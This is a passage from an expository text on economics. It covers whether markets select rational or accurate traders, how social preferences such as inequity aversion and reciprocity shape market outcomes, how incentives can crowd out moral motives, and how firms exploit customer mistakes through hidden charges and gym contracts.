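Mira succeeds because of how she bets as well as what she believes. A trader who knows the true chance and wants the highest expected winnings should put everything on rain, since a ticket worth 60 cents on average costs 55. He will lose all his money in the first dry period. He is perfectly rational, because his preferences are consistent and his belief is correct, but selection removes him sooner than it removes Jonas.

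### When accuracy decides who survives

People usually choose how much to save and how much risk to take, and Alvaro Sandroni allowed for this in 2000. He assumed that markets are complete (people can buy a ticket on every possible event), that everyone is equally patient, and that the economy's total output stays within fixed limits. He also excluded people who are willing to risk having nothing, like the reckless trader above. Under these conditions, he proved that people who keep making less accurate predictions than others eventually lose almost all their wealth.

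Lawrence Blume and David Easley generalised the result in 2006. They showed that, under similar conditions, only people's beliefs and patience determine who survives in a Pareto-efficient allocation. This applies to every competitive equilibrium with complete markets, because such equilibria are Pareto efficient by the first welfare theorem.

The main step of the argument is short. Before trading starts, each person can buy goods for delivery after any particular sequence of wet and dry periods. Each buys until the last dollar spent on every sequence brings the same expected benefit. For two people, this implies

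u₂′(c₂) / u₁′(c₁) = k × (β₁/β₂)ᵗ × (P₁/P₂).

Here c is what a person consumes after t periods of a given sequence, and u′(c) is the benefit of consuming a little more. The discount factor is β, and P is the probability the person assigned to that sequence in advance. The constant k depends on what they own at the start.

If both are equally patient, the middle term is 1. With Mira as person 1 and Jonas as person 2, P₁/P₂ grows by about 2% per period, because Mira gives a higher probability to what typically happens. The left side must therefore grow without limit too. Total output is limited, so the value of extra consumption to Mira cannot approach zero. The value of extra consumption to Jonas must then rise without limit, which happens only if his consumption falls toward zero. Their attitudes to risk affect only how quickly it falls.

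Jonas can survive if he is more patient than Mira. If β is 0.975 for him and 0.95 for her, the middle term shrinks by about 2.6% per period, which outweighs the 2% growth in P₁/P₂. Mira then disappears, although she is always right about the weather.

Both theorems can fail when markets are incomplete, because the person with better beliefs may have no way to bet on them. Suppose a man wrongly fears that he will lose his job, so he saves half his pay. A colleague knows that the jobs are safe and saves a tenth of hers. They put their savings in the same bank, which is the only investment available. His mistake makes him richer than her. If she could sell him insurance against losing his job, she would gradually gain money from his premiums, but nobody offers such insurance.

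### Rich for the wrong reasons

Biased traders may also prosper because they take more risk. Suppose an asset gains 30% or loses 20% each period with equal probability, while cash earns nothing. The table shows typical growth for investors who keep a fixed share of their wealth in the asset.

| Share in the asset | Typical growth per period |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 2.0% |
| 200%, using borrowed money | −2.0% |

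A rational woman who dislikes risk may well put 25% of her wealth into a risky investment. A man who dislikes risk just as much but underestimates the danger may put in 75%. After 50 periods, $100 typically becomes $169 for her and $275 for him, so some overconfidence can help a trader's wealth survive. But an even more overconfident investor who borrows to invest 200% will typically lose most of his money.

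J. Bradford De Long and colleagues showed in 1991 that noise traders, who trade on biased beliefs, can come to own most of the wealth in a market. But the researchers assumed that these traders did not affect prices. In a real market, the traders' purchases would raise the price of risky assets and reduce their return.

Survival also differs from influence over prices, because a trader with little wealth can still move a price a lot. Suppose people can buy tickets that pay $1 if there is an earthquake, which has a probability of one in a thousand. Accurate traders own 99% of all wealth and put a thousandth of it into these tickets. An alarmist owns the other 1% and puts half of that into the tickets. The price is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 dollars, or about 0.6 cents, which is six times the correct price of 0.1 cents.

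In this simple market, his influence fades as he loses money. Leonid Kogan and colleagues showed in 2006 that under other attitudes to risk, irrational traders can keep affecting prices even when they hold almost none of the wealth. Their bets would make them rich in some unlikely futures, and today's prices depend partly on what would happen in those futures. Friedman's argument assumes that traders who have lost nearly all their money no longer affect prices, which is not always true.

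### Learning fast enough

Mira knew the chance of rain from the start, but most traders have to learn it. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two ways of learning in the kind of market where Mira and Jonas trade. Bayesian learners start with a list of possible theories, give each one a probability and update it by the laws of probability. No-regret learners work without such a list, adjusting their investments so that, over time, they do almost as well per period as they would have with the best fixed division of their money.

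An investor's regret is the logarithm of the wealth she would have had with that best division, chosen in hindsight, minus the logarithm of the wealth she has. For two investors who start out equally rich,

ln(wealth₁/wealth₂) = regret₂ − regret₁.

An investor therefore survives only if her regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount. Computer scientists usually count a learner as successful if its regret per period falls to zero, but this is not enough for survival, because total regret can still grow without limit.

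Suppose Lena knows nothing about the weather and estimates the chance of rain from the record. After 10,000 periods, her estimate is typically within half a percentage point of the truth. But she invested badly while she was learning, and she still makes small errors. The table compares her with two Bayesians. One starts out believing that the chance of rain is equally likely to be 50%, 60% or 70%. The other starts the same way, but with 59% in place of 60%.

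| Periods | Lena | Bayesian with 60% on her list | Bayesian with 59% on her list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 33% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 33% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 33% | Less than a billionth |

The figures show typical wealth as a share of Mira's, if everyone starts with the same amount. The first Bayesian invests as if she had divided her money equally among three fund managers, each of whom sticks to one theory. The manager who believes in 60% does exactly as well as Mira, so the Bayesian always has at least a third of Mira's wealth. Lena's share keeps falling, which illustrates Easley and colleagues' point that low regret does not ensure survival.

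The second Bayesian becomes certain that the chance is 59%, because that is the closest theory on her list. Her error costs her only about 0.02% per period, but it never shrinks, so Lena overtakes her after about 14,000 periods. If a period is a trading day, that is more than 50 years, so in practice a nearly correct theory may serve an investor very well. Easley and colleagues found that with half the error, such a Bayesian can last roughly four times as long against one whose list includes the truth.

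They also proved that tiny mistakes in updating can eventually ruin a trader. Suppose a Bayesian has the right theory on her list but in each period randomly gives new evidence slightly too much or too little weight. The errors average out to zero, yet she gradually forgets old evidence and never settles permanently on the right theory. Any rival who does settle on it eventually takes all her wealth. But if her weights are off by 1%, she takes about 14,000 periods to forget half of what she has learned and remains almost certain of the right theory nearly all the time. The theorem is therefore more relevant to the very long run than to any market that people are likely to trade in.

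A change in the chance of rain is a more practical danger for a Bayesian. Suppose the chance is 60% for 1,000 periods and then falls to 50%, and she considered both figures possible from the start. By the time it falls, she is so sure of 60% that she typically needs about another 1,000 periods before she finds 50% equally likely. Easley and colleagues propose adding a little probability to every theory after each update, so that she never rules one out completely. They also propose a method that starts with Bayesian learning and switches permanently to a no-regret rule if the Bayesian falls too far behind.

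All these results depend on compounding. If people earn something each period and do not need past profits to continue, slow learners may keep making a living.

### Models in which biased traders persist

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, offers a different explanation of why irrational traders have not disappeared. In this evolutionary model, published in October 2026, x is the share of traders who follow disciplined rules, and the rest rely on emotion or rules of thumb. Their rates of growth are

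disciplined: a + b(1 − x) − κ_R,

other: c + dx − κ_N.

Here κ_R and κ_N are the costs of disciplined traders and other traders, respectively. When b and d are positive, disciplined traders profit from the others' mistakes, while the others benefit because disciplined traders improve prices and make trading easier. Each type does better when the other is common, so the market can settle on a mixture. With a = c = 1, b = 1, d = 0.6, κ_R = 0.4 and κ_N = 0, 37.5% of traders end up disciplined. Cheaper algorithmic trading raises that share, but it removes the other type only if the cost advantage is large enough. If the two types harm each other instead, one takes over, and the starting mixture can determine which.

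The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumed payoffs. The model has no prices and no data. It also leaves unspecified who pays for the profits that disciplined traders make from mistakes. If the other traders pay for them, each loses bx, because total gains of b·x(1 − x) come from a group of size 1 − x. When this loss is subtracted in the numerical example, disciplined traders instead take over the whole market. The model therefore shows that irrational traders could persist if they gain enough from rational ones, but not that they do.

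Innocenti and Rozzi (2026), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection*, simulated people who interpret news in different ways. Conformists, who interpret each signal in the way that brings them closest to the average belief, became the largest group and did better even than people who knew exactly how reliable the signals were. But nobody in the model is fully rational, so this doesn't show that biased people do better than rational ones. A firm's success is decided afresh in each period, yet everyone adds up signals as though they were all about one permanent fact. If signals are 70% reliable, someone who has seen three more good signals than bad ones is 93% sure of success, even if the true chance is 50%. Conformists avoid such extremes by staying near the average.

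The average is a useful guide because selection keeps removing people whose beliefs are far from the truth. But here, too, the model assumes this selection, since accurate people survive more often by definition, not because they win money from others. Innocenti and Rozzi also cite work by Massari, who found that financial markets may reward people for reacting too little to news when their models are wrong.

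### People who cannot go bankrupt for being inconsistent

A firm that loses money year after year has to close. Consumers and workers who choose badly can become poorer, but competition does not replace them with people who choose better. The woman in the money pump paid three fees and ended up where she began, and if she has a job, she can do the same next month. A worker who picks a career that does not suit him may be unhappy for decades, but he will still be paid.

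Many investors are also workers, and their wages can keep them in markets that would otherwise remove them. Suppose Jonas's wealth falls by 2% per period relative to Mira's, but each period he adds savings from his salary worth 1% of her wealth. His wealth then settles at about half of hers instead of falling to nothing, since 2% of a half is 1%, and he continues to influence prices for as long as he has a salary.

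Debra Satz and John Ferejohn (1994) argued in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* that rational-choice theory is most convincing when people's circumstances leave them few options. A firm in a competitive market has to pursue profit to survive, whatever its managers care about, so an economist can predict much of what it does without knowing their psychology. But nothing in a consumer's situation determines whether he should prefer coffee or bread. They made the same comparison between political parties, which have to win votes, and voters, who can choose badly without losing their right to vote.

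On this account, the theory's success with firms is not evidence that managers reason especially well. The account also suggests that the theory should work less well for firms that face little competition. A street stall with ten competitors cannot overcharge for long, but a monopolist with large profits can make many mistakes and stay in business.

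## Whether traders have to be self-interested

Consumers and workers face less pressure than firms to pursue profit, so they have more room to act on kindness, spite or principle. The no-loss rule in Gode and Sunder's markets suggests that a double auction needs only a minimal form of self-interest. But real traders, unlike those in Gode and Sunder's markets, sometimes have feelings about one another.

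### Edgeworth's first principle

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that "the first principle of Economics" is that self-interest alone drives every agent. He did not believe this of people in general. Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) quotes Edgeworth's view that the typical man of his century was "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian". But Edgeworth thought the principle held in war and trade, where moral feelings seemed to him too weak to matter.

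Sen objected that Edgeworth had compared egoism with only one alternative, utilitarianism, which requires caring about everyone's happiness. Most people fall between the two. They care about their families, friends, colleagues or social class, and Sen thought it hard to deny that such loyalties affect negotiations and contracts.

Economists kept the assumption of self-interest partly because they were asking what would happen if people acted on it. Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn wrote in their textbook on general equilibrium that most people would expect an economy run on individual greed to end in chaos. A theorist who wants to know whether it must end that way has to assume greed, whatever people are really like. Sen accepted this exercise as legitimate, but it doesn't show how closely actual people fit the model.

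Other economists made the assumption of self-interest true by definition. If a woman chooses x over y, they say she has "revealed" a preference for x, and they give x a higher utility number. Anyone who chooses consistently then maximises her own utility, even if she gives away everything she owns. In this sense "everyone is self-interested" means only that people choose consistently, so it cannot support any conclusion that depends on people seeking their own gain.

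### Disregarding the other party

The English economist Philip Wicksteed proposed a narrower assumption in 1910. He claimed that the mark of an economic relation is "non-tuism", from the Latin *tu*, "you" (quoted in Liberty Fund's *Philip Wicksteed on "non-tuism" in economic relations (1910)*). An egoist considers only himself, whereas a non-tuist "may consider anyone but you", a phrase of Wicksteed's that Martin (2026) quotes in *Talking Tuism and Ruminating on Rules*.

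Martin describes a man who buys canned food for a food bank. He could pay $1.00 for a can priced at $0.99, but he keeps the penny. His purpose is altruistic, yet he treats the seller exactly as an egoist would.

The same holds in the honey market. Suppose Ana is buying for a sick friend, and Dov gives his profits to a flood fund. Ana still wants to pay as little as possible and Dov still wants to charge as much as possible, so the market clears between $5 and $7 as before. The outcome might change if Luis paid Eli extra out of pity, or refused to buy from him because of his religion. Non-tuism rules out both kindness and hostility towards a trading partner.

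Outside markets, people often consider the other party. In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person some money and lets her share it with a second person, who has no say. Many people share. Martin points out that someone who only wanted to help the needy would keep the money and donate it later, since a fellow participant is unlikely to be poor. The gift therefore suggests concern for the particular person one is dealing with, which Wicksteed's trader lacks.

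### Sympathy and commitment

Sen's own criticism went further. He distinguished two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. Your concern is sympathy if hearing about torture makes you sick, and commitment if hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

Sen regarded acts of sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, because a sympathetic person shares other people's pleasure or pain. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that such a person may not be aiming at her own welfare, even if she gains by helping. He thinks sympathy and self-interest differ in the person's reason for acting, not in how good she expects to feel afterwards.

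Sen illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed and says he would have taken the small one. "Then why complain?" says his friend. "That's the one you've got." If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of politeness, while still wanting the large one.

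Sympathy fits fairly easily into economic theory, because an economist can add other people's welfare to the things a person enjoys. Commitment is harder. Suppose a man pays $2 extra for coffee because he thinks it wrong to underpay farmers, though their poverty does not upset him and he gets no pleasure from helping. An economist who infers welfare from willingness to pay will record the $2 as a benefit to him. Sen thought traditional theory relied on treating choice and welfare as the same thing, and that a person with a single ranking for all purposes would be close to "a social moron".

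Committed people can still be rational. Sen later argued, in *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, that a person can have good reason to pursue aims other than self-interest, and even to follow rules that go beyond their own goals.

### Caring about others without showing it

A market of people who care about one another may still look like a market of self-interested people. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2011) shows when this happens. In its model, people may care about what others consume and what others could afford. Everyone takes prices as given, as in the first welfare theorem.

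The main condition is separability, which means that a person's ranking of bundles for herself does not depend on what other people have. Her utility can then take the form

U = V(m(x), others),

where x is her own bundle, m(x) is the satisfaction she gets from it, and "others" covers everything about other people. She must also always prefer more satisfaction for herself, given what others have. Under these conditions, her purchases depend only on prices and her own income. The converse is also true if her purchases respond smoothly to both: anyone who shops like an egoist must have separable preferences.

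For example, suppose Ruth's utility is her own satisfaction from coffee and bread plus half of Sam's satisfaction. She has $100 to spend. Sam's purchases depend on his income and on prices, and Ruth is too small a customer to affect either, so she does best by buying the basket she enjoys most. She would buy the same basket if she envied Sam or had never heard of him.

The condition fails if Ruth wants a bicycle only when Sam has one to ride with her. It also fails if she feels so guilty about being richer than Sam that she would rather have less. In either case, the equilibrium may differ from that of an economy of egoists.

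When the condition holds for everyone, the equilibria are the same as if nobody cared about anyone else, so economists cannot tell from prices and purchases whether people are altruistic or selfish. Becker's example of random shoppers similarly implies that the law of demand holds whether or not people are rational. Economists therefore cannot use orderly markets as evidence that people are rational or selfish.

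Shopping is a poor way for Ruth to help Sam. In a comment on Farrell (2010), *In Defense of Selfish Rationalism*, the economist John Quiggin suggested that it usually makes sense to buy and sell as an egoist would and to pursue other goals elsewhere. He allowed for possible exceptions such as Fair Trade coffee, but noted that these depend on people organising outside the market.

### What happens to efficiency

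The first welfare theorem is harder to preserve when traders care about each other. In the proof, Bob preferred some alternative to the equilibrium, so he must have been unable to afford his share of it. This no longer follows if Bob cares about Sam, because he may prefer the alternative for what Sam gets in it, even though he could have afforded his own share.

Suppose Ruth and Tom have $100 each and Sam has nothing. Ruth and Tom each value a dollar for Sam as much as 60 cents for themselves. Neither will give Sam anything on their own, because giving a dollar costs them a dollar and is worth only 60 cents to them. But if both give $20, Sam has $40, which is worth $24 to each of them, so all three are better off.

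| | Ruth's utility | Tom's utility | Sam's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Only Ruth gives $20 | 92 | 112 | 20 |
| Both give $20 | 104 | 104 | 40 |

Both would vote for a tax that made them give, though each would rather let the other do the giving. Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues used a similar example in a 2009 draft of *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* to show that private gifts may not restore efficiency. They proved that if people care about what others can afford, an equilibrium is efficient at its own prices exactly when no redistribution of income would help some people without harming anyone.

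Given the final distribution of income, the market still uses every opportunity to increase people's satisfaction from their own goods, so it realises the surplus that economists normally measure. But it may miss gains that people would get from one another's welfare.

Under the second welfare theorem, a related result, a government can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Dufwenberg and colleagues showed that this still holds for people who care about each other's satisfaction, as long as any extra goods could be divided so that everyone gained. To show how it can fail without that condition, they describe a hateful society of two people, each of whom minds the other's satisfaction twice as much as they value their own. If each gets one unit of satisfaction, each has a utility of 1 − 2 = −1. If they throw everything away, each has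 a utility of zero. This is Pareto efficient, because no other outcome would make one of them better off without hurting the other, but no market would produce it.

### Fair in bargaining, selfish in a market

Experiments show how much the setting matters. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, say $10, with a responder, who can either accept the split or refuse it and leave both with nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept a cent, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

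Alvin Roth and colleagues (1991) ran this game in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. They also ran a market version there, in which nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept or refuse only the highest offer. Werner Güth and colleagues (1997) reported a game in which several responders competed for a single proposer's offer. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) compare the results in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*.

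| Game | What proposers offered |
|---|---|
| One proposer, one responder | 40% to 50% of the money in 70% of final offers, and less than 20% in only 3% |
| Nine proposers, one responder | The highest offer reached the selfish prediction of 100% within about six rounds |
| One proposer, several responders | 15% on average in the fifth and last round |

Responders in Slovenia and the United States rejected bargaining offers more often than responders in Japan and Israel did, but the market game quickly reached the same lopsided result in all four countries. *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998) cites other laboratory markets that settled at the competitive equilibrium even when it gave one side the entire gain.

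One might conclude that markets make people selfish. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt showed that the same preferences can explain both kinds of behaviour. They assumed that some people dislike inequality, particularly when they are the ones who have less. For two people, the utility of person i is

U = xᵢ − α·max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β·max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

Here xᵢ is the person's own money and xⱼ is the other person's. α measures how much she minds having less than the other person, and β how much she minds having more. They assumed that β is at least zero, no greater than α, and less than 1. For a selfish person, both α and β are zero.

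Suppose a responder with an α of 0.75 is offered s dollars out of $10. If she accepts an offer below $5, she gets 10 − 2s dollars less than the proposer. Her utility is then s − 0.75(10 − 2s) = 2.5s − 7.5, which is negative if s is less than 3. If she refuses, both players get nothing and her utility is zero, so she refuses any offer below $3. In general, a responder refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α).

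A selfish proposer who knows this will offer her $3. A proposer who dislikes being ahead strongly enough (β above 0.5) will offer half, because each dollar he gives her narrows the gap between them by two. A generous offer may therefore come from a fair person or from a selfish one who fears a refusal.

Suppose this proposer has eight rivals, an α of 0.75 and a β of 0.4. Counting the responder, there are ten players, so he averages his gaps over the other nine. The best rival offer is $8, and the responder will accept it.

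- If he lets the rival win, he gets nothing, while the responder gets $8 and the rival gets $2. His utility is −0.75 × (8 + 2)/9, or about −0.83.
- If he offers $8.10 and wins, he gets $1.90. He is $6.20 behind the responder and $1.90 ahead of eight rivals. His utility is 1.90 − 0.75 × 6.20/9 − 0.4 × 15.20/9, or about 0.71.

A proposer who dislikes inequality should still outbid his rivals, even though a higher offer makes the responder richer still, because somebody will give the responder most of the money anyway. His rivals reason the same way, so the offers rise until the responder gets all $10. Fehr and Schmidt proved that this happens for every combination of α and β they allow.

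The explanation works only if no single proposer can prevent an unequal result. To show this, Fehr and Schmidt imagined a version in which the winning proposer could withdraw at the last moment and leave everyone with nothing. A responder might then prefer an even split to a better offer that the proposer might withdraw, and competition would have much less effect.

Other models also fit. Costa-Gomes and Zauner, in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, explained the main results from the four countries with a model in which responders, on average, disliked the proposers' earnings. Martin also reports a complaint by Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson, who replaced "inequity aversion" with "enviousness" in a passage by Fehr and Schmidt and found that it made just as much sense. The mathematics describes how people depart from selfishness without establishing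 why they do.

### When the contract leaves something out

A proposer in these games could not cheat the responder after they had agreed, but in many real deals one side can. A contract may specify a worker's hours and wage but not her care or initiative, and a customer may not learn that a repair was bad until the car breaks down again. Selfish people will trade less in such cases, or not at all, unless the other side gains by behaving well.

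Ernst Fehr, Georg Kirchsteiger and Arno Riedl tested this in 1993. In a market with more workers than jobs, firms offered wages, and workers accepted or waited for a better offer. Each worker who took a job then chose an effort level from 0.1 to 1, and the firm could do nothing about her choice. Neither knew who the other was, so a worker could not earn a reputation for working hard.

A firm earned (126 − wage) × effort. A worker earned her wage minus 26 and minus the cost of her effort, which rose from 0 at an effort of 0.1 to 4 at 0.4 and 18 at 1. Selfish workers would always choose an effort of 0.1. Selfish firms would expect this and pay about 30, just enough to fill the job.

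The average wage was in fact 72 and the average effort was 0.4. The table shows what a firm and a worker would earn at combinations of wage and effort close to these averages.

| | Firm earns | Worker earns |
|---|---|---|
| Wage of 30, effort of 0.1 | 9.6 | 4 |
| Wage of 70, effort of 0.1 | 5.6 | 44 |
| Wage of 70, effort of 0.4 | 22.4 | 40 |

Both sides do much better with high wages and moderate effort than with the selfish outcome, but this depends on the worker giving up 4 points she could have kept. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes such reciprocity from cooperation between people who expect to meet again, because a reciprocal person responds to kindness even when she has nothing more to gain.

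Fehr and Schmidt's utility function can explain the exchange. At a wage of 70, raising her effort from 0.1 to 0.4 costs the worker 4 points but cuts her lead over the firm from 38.4 to 17.6. She will work harder if her β is above 4/20.8, or about 0.19. At a wage of 30, she is already behind the firm, and more effort would put her further behind. If enough workers are like her, even a selfish firm may therefore pay well, and it has no reason to hire an unemployed worker who offers to do the job for less.

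The market in this experiment did not clear, since some workers were still looking for jobs at the going wage. Yet those who traded gained far more than they could have at the competitive wage. Labour markets differ from markets for simple goods, where, as Fehr and Schmidt note, customers have no similar way to punish or reward a seller after the deal.

Later research found that this exchange of gifts does occur but is fragile. Gary Charness and colleagues reported in 2004 that it weakened considerably when the instructions included a full table of payoffs. In 2006 Uri Gneezy and John List hired students to enter library data for $12 an hour, then unexpectedly paid some of them $20 an hour. The better-paid students entered 27% more in the first 90 minutes, but the difference then disappeared. In a similar job in Germany, Sebastian Kube and colleagues found that an unexpected pay cut reduced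 output by more than 20%, while an equally large rise had no clear effect. Workers seem to punish a wage they consider unfair more reliably than they repay a generous one, as one would expect if α is larger than β.

### When a payment replaces a duty

Adding a payment or a fine does not always make people act better when they already act well for moral reasons. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel, in work published in 2000. Parents sometimes came late, and a teacher had to stay with their children. Six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, about $3, for parents more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine, parents kept coming late as often as they had under the fine.

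Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had come to see the fine as a price. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now thought they were buying an extra half hour of childcare, and it was cheap. After the fine ended, they seem to have thought of the extra childcare as free.

The size of a payment matters too. In another study the same year, Gneezy and Rustichini sent pairs of high-school students from door to door to collect for charity. Some pairs got only a speech about the importance of the work, while the researchers promised others a percentage of what they collected, paid from separate funds.

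| Payment to the students | Average amount collected |
|---|---|
| None | 239 shekels |
| 1% of the takings | 154 shekels |
| 10% of the takings | 219 shekels |

The larger payment worked better than the smaller one, as self-interest predicts, but neither did better than no payment. The payment seems to have changed how the students saw the task, and even the 10% payment did not fully make up for that.

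The economist Samuel Bowles reviewed 41 experiments in 2008 and concluded that incentives can weaken moral motives when they signal distrust or suggest that selfishness is appropriate. But he does not oppose incentives in general. One of his favourite examples is Ireland's 2002 tax on plastic bags, which cut their use by about 90% within weeks. A publicity campaign had presented the tax as a way to protect the countryside, so people probably saw it as support for a duty they already accepted.

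Displacement is less common outside the laboratory than the day-care study might suggest. Critics have long feared that paying for blood would deter donors, and a Swedish experiment published in 2008 partly supported them. Among women, an offer of about $7 reduced the share willing to become donors from 52% to 30%, though it had no significant effect on men. But when Nicola Lacetera and colleagues reviewed field studies in 2013, they found that 18 of 19 rewards had increased blood donations. In another Swedish trial, published in 2021, a payment of about $24 raised Covid vaccination rates by four percentage points, and a later study found no sign that such payments had harmed people's sense of duty. Gneezy and Rustichini's fine was also small, and a fine of $50 might well have brought the parents in on time.

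### Designing for knaves

In 1741, David Hume gave a practical reason for assuming self-interest. When designing a government, he wrote, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who cares only about his private interest. Hume admitted that this was false of most people, but he argued that a constitution should work even when the people in power are scoundrels.

Henry Farrell defends selfish models on similar grounds. He addresses people on the left, whose plans for reform often assume that others are kind and sociable. He argues that a plan that would work even among egoists is likely to work under many other conditions. He applies the same test to claims about markets. Selfish people with the power to do so will often choose a larger share of a smaller total, so one cannot assume that they will create efficient institutions.

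This is a good test of whether an institution can survive bad behaviour. It's less useful for choosing the best institution, because rules that restrain knaves may also change how everyone else behaves. Suppose a firm has 100 workers. Without a quota, 80 would produce 10 units a day because they are conscientious, and 20 would produce 2. If the manager enforced a quota of 7, the conscientious workers would resent it and produce only 7.

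| | Output the manager expects if all are knaves | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| No quota | 200 | 840 |
| Quota of 7 | 700 | 700 |

A manager who expects every worker to do the minimum will impose the quota and lose 140 units a day. She will not discover the mistake, because under the quota every worker does the minimum. The quota would be worth having only if more than 37 of the workers were knaves.

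Something like this may have happened in Boston in 2001. Bowles recounts that the fire commissioner, who suspected firefighters of taking Mondays and Fridays off, capped their unlimited paid sick leave at 15 days and cut the pay of anyone who exceeded it. The number who called in sick over Christmas and New Year rose tenfold. This is a single case, though, and the rise may have had other causes, such as a dispute over pay.

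Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published a more careful test in 2006. One person had 120 points and could give some to a second person, who received double the amount. The second person first chose whether to demand a minimum. When the minimum was 10 points, people gave an average of 17.5 if it was demanded and 23 if it wasn't. When the minimum was 20, they gave about the same either way, because the demand forced the most selfish people to give 20 points instead of nothing.

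Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with the lower minimums and reported in 2012 that the resentment was mostly much weaker than in the original. In their groups, people who demanded a minimum usually did better. Hume's advice therefore does little harm where controls cause little resentment or knaves are common, and it does the most harm where people would have done much more than any rule could require.

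## When self-interest exploits errors or weakens competition

Hume wanted rules that would restrain knaves. In a market, competition should restrain selfish sellers, because a customer who gets a bad deal from one can go to another. But this protection can fail if customers do not notice they are overpaying, or if sellers stop undercutting one another.

### The $80 hotel room

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, asked why competition does not stop firms from hiding charges. In their main example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests book it without thinking about extras such as parking, phone calls and room service, then spend $20 on them. The extras cost the hotel nothing. Competition drives the price of the room down to $80, so the hotel takes in $100 per guest and just covers its costs.

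An honest rival now charges $100 for a room with the extras included, and advertises that other hotels overcharge for theirs. Suppose everyone sees the advertisement and believes it. Guests who know about the extras can avoid them at the $80 hotel, for instance by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis instead of renting a car. The inconvenience costs them the equivalent of $10.

| | Total cost at the $80 hotel | Total cost at the honest hotel |
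|---|---|---|
| Unwary guest | $80 + $20 = $100 | $100 |
| Informed guest | $80 + $10 = $90 | $100 |

Guests learn from the advertisement how to get a bargain from the competitor, so the honest hotel gains no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The $80 hotel has no reason to educate guests either, because it loses $20 on each one who avoids the extras. It also can't turn informed guests away, because it can't tell them from other guests when they book.

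If some guests are informed from the start and a share α are unwary, competition lowers the price of the room by the average income from extras, which is 20α. An informed guest's total cost, including $10 to avoid the extras, is then 100 − 20α + 10, which is less than $100 if α is more than one half. In general, hidden charges can survive if α is greater than *e*/*p*, where *e* is the cost of avoiding the extras and *p* is the most that the hotel can charge for them.

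When three quarters of guests are unwary, the room costs $85. Unwary guests pay $105 in all, while informed guests bear a total cost of $95, including the inconvenience of avoiding the extras, so the unwary subsidise the informed. That inconvenience is wasteful because the hotel could have provided the extras at no cost to itself. Informing a few more guests increases the waste, until the unwary become a minority and hotels do better by revealing their prices.

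If all customers were rational, firms would not hide prices. Customers would assume that any hidden price was high, so a hotel with cheap extras would gain by advertising their prices. Self-interest alone does not protect customers, because they also have to think about the extras.

Some buyers would not have bought a product at all if they had known its full cost. Gabaix and Laibson mention $50 printers whose ink and other running costs come to at least ten times the purchase price. In a survey they cite, only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

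### Paying for exercise that never happens

Customers can also misjudge their own behaviour even when the firm hides nothing. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for about three years. At two of the clubs, the standard monthly contract cost $70 to $85, while a ten-visit pass cost $100.

Members who paid more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17. About 80% of monthly members would have saved money by paying per visit. On average, they could have saved about $600 of the $1,400 they paid over their membership.

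The likely reason is that users predicted 9.5 visits a month but made 4.17. At $80 a month, 9.5 visits would have cost $8.42 each, so the monthly contract would have been a good choice if the forecast had been right.

Members also cancelled an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit. Monthly members paid extra for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled, whereas the annual contract ended unless the member signed up again.

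DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is that people were overconfident about their future self-control or how organised they would be. Some people may have wanted a flat fee to push themselves to exercise. That could explain the high price per visit, but not the wrong forecasts or the slow cancellations. Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings, but not the forecasts.

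The cheaper option was on the same price list, so a rival could not win these customers just by offering it. The rival would have to persuade them that they would rarely exercise, and those it persuaded would spend less.

### Can a firm profit by correcting mistakes?

The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competition should end hidden charges. A firm could offer customers a lower total cost, explain the saving to them, and keep part of it as profit. Other economists add that overcharging damages a firm's reputation, and that customers can turn to advisers and comparison services.

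Experience can make honesty profitable if customers learn quickly enough. Gabaix and Laibson extend their model so that customers face the same charge many times. Suppose a bank charges a $20 fee that costs $10 to avoid, and each customer faces it ten times. All customers start out unwary. If they pay the fee every time, competition forces the bank to give away $200 with each new account. An informed customer takes the $200, spends $100 avoiding the fees, and has no reason to switch to an honest bank.

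If customers instead learn to avoid the fee after paying it four times, the bank can give away only $80. That is less than the $100 it costs an informed customer to avoid the fee ten times, so an honest bank can now win customers by educating them.

Bank customers do learn. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues that people pay fewer such fees the longer they have had an account. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and banks invent new charges.

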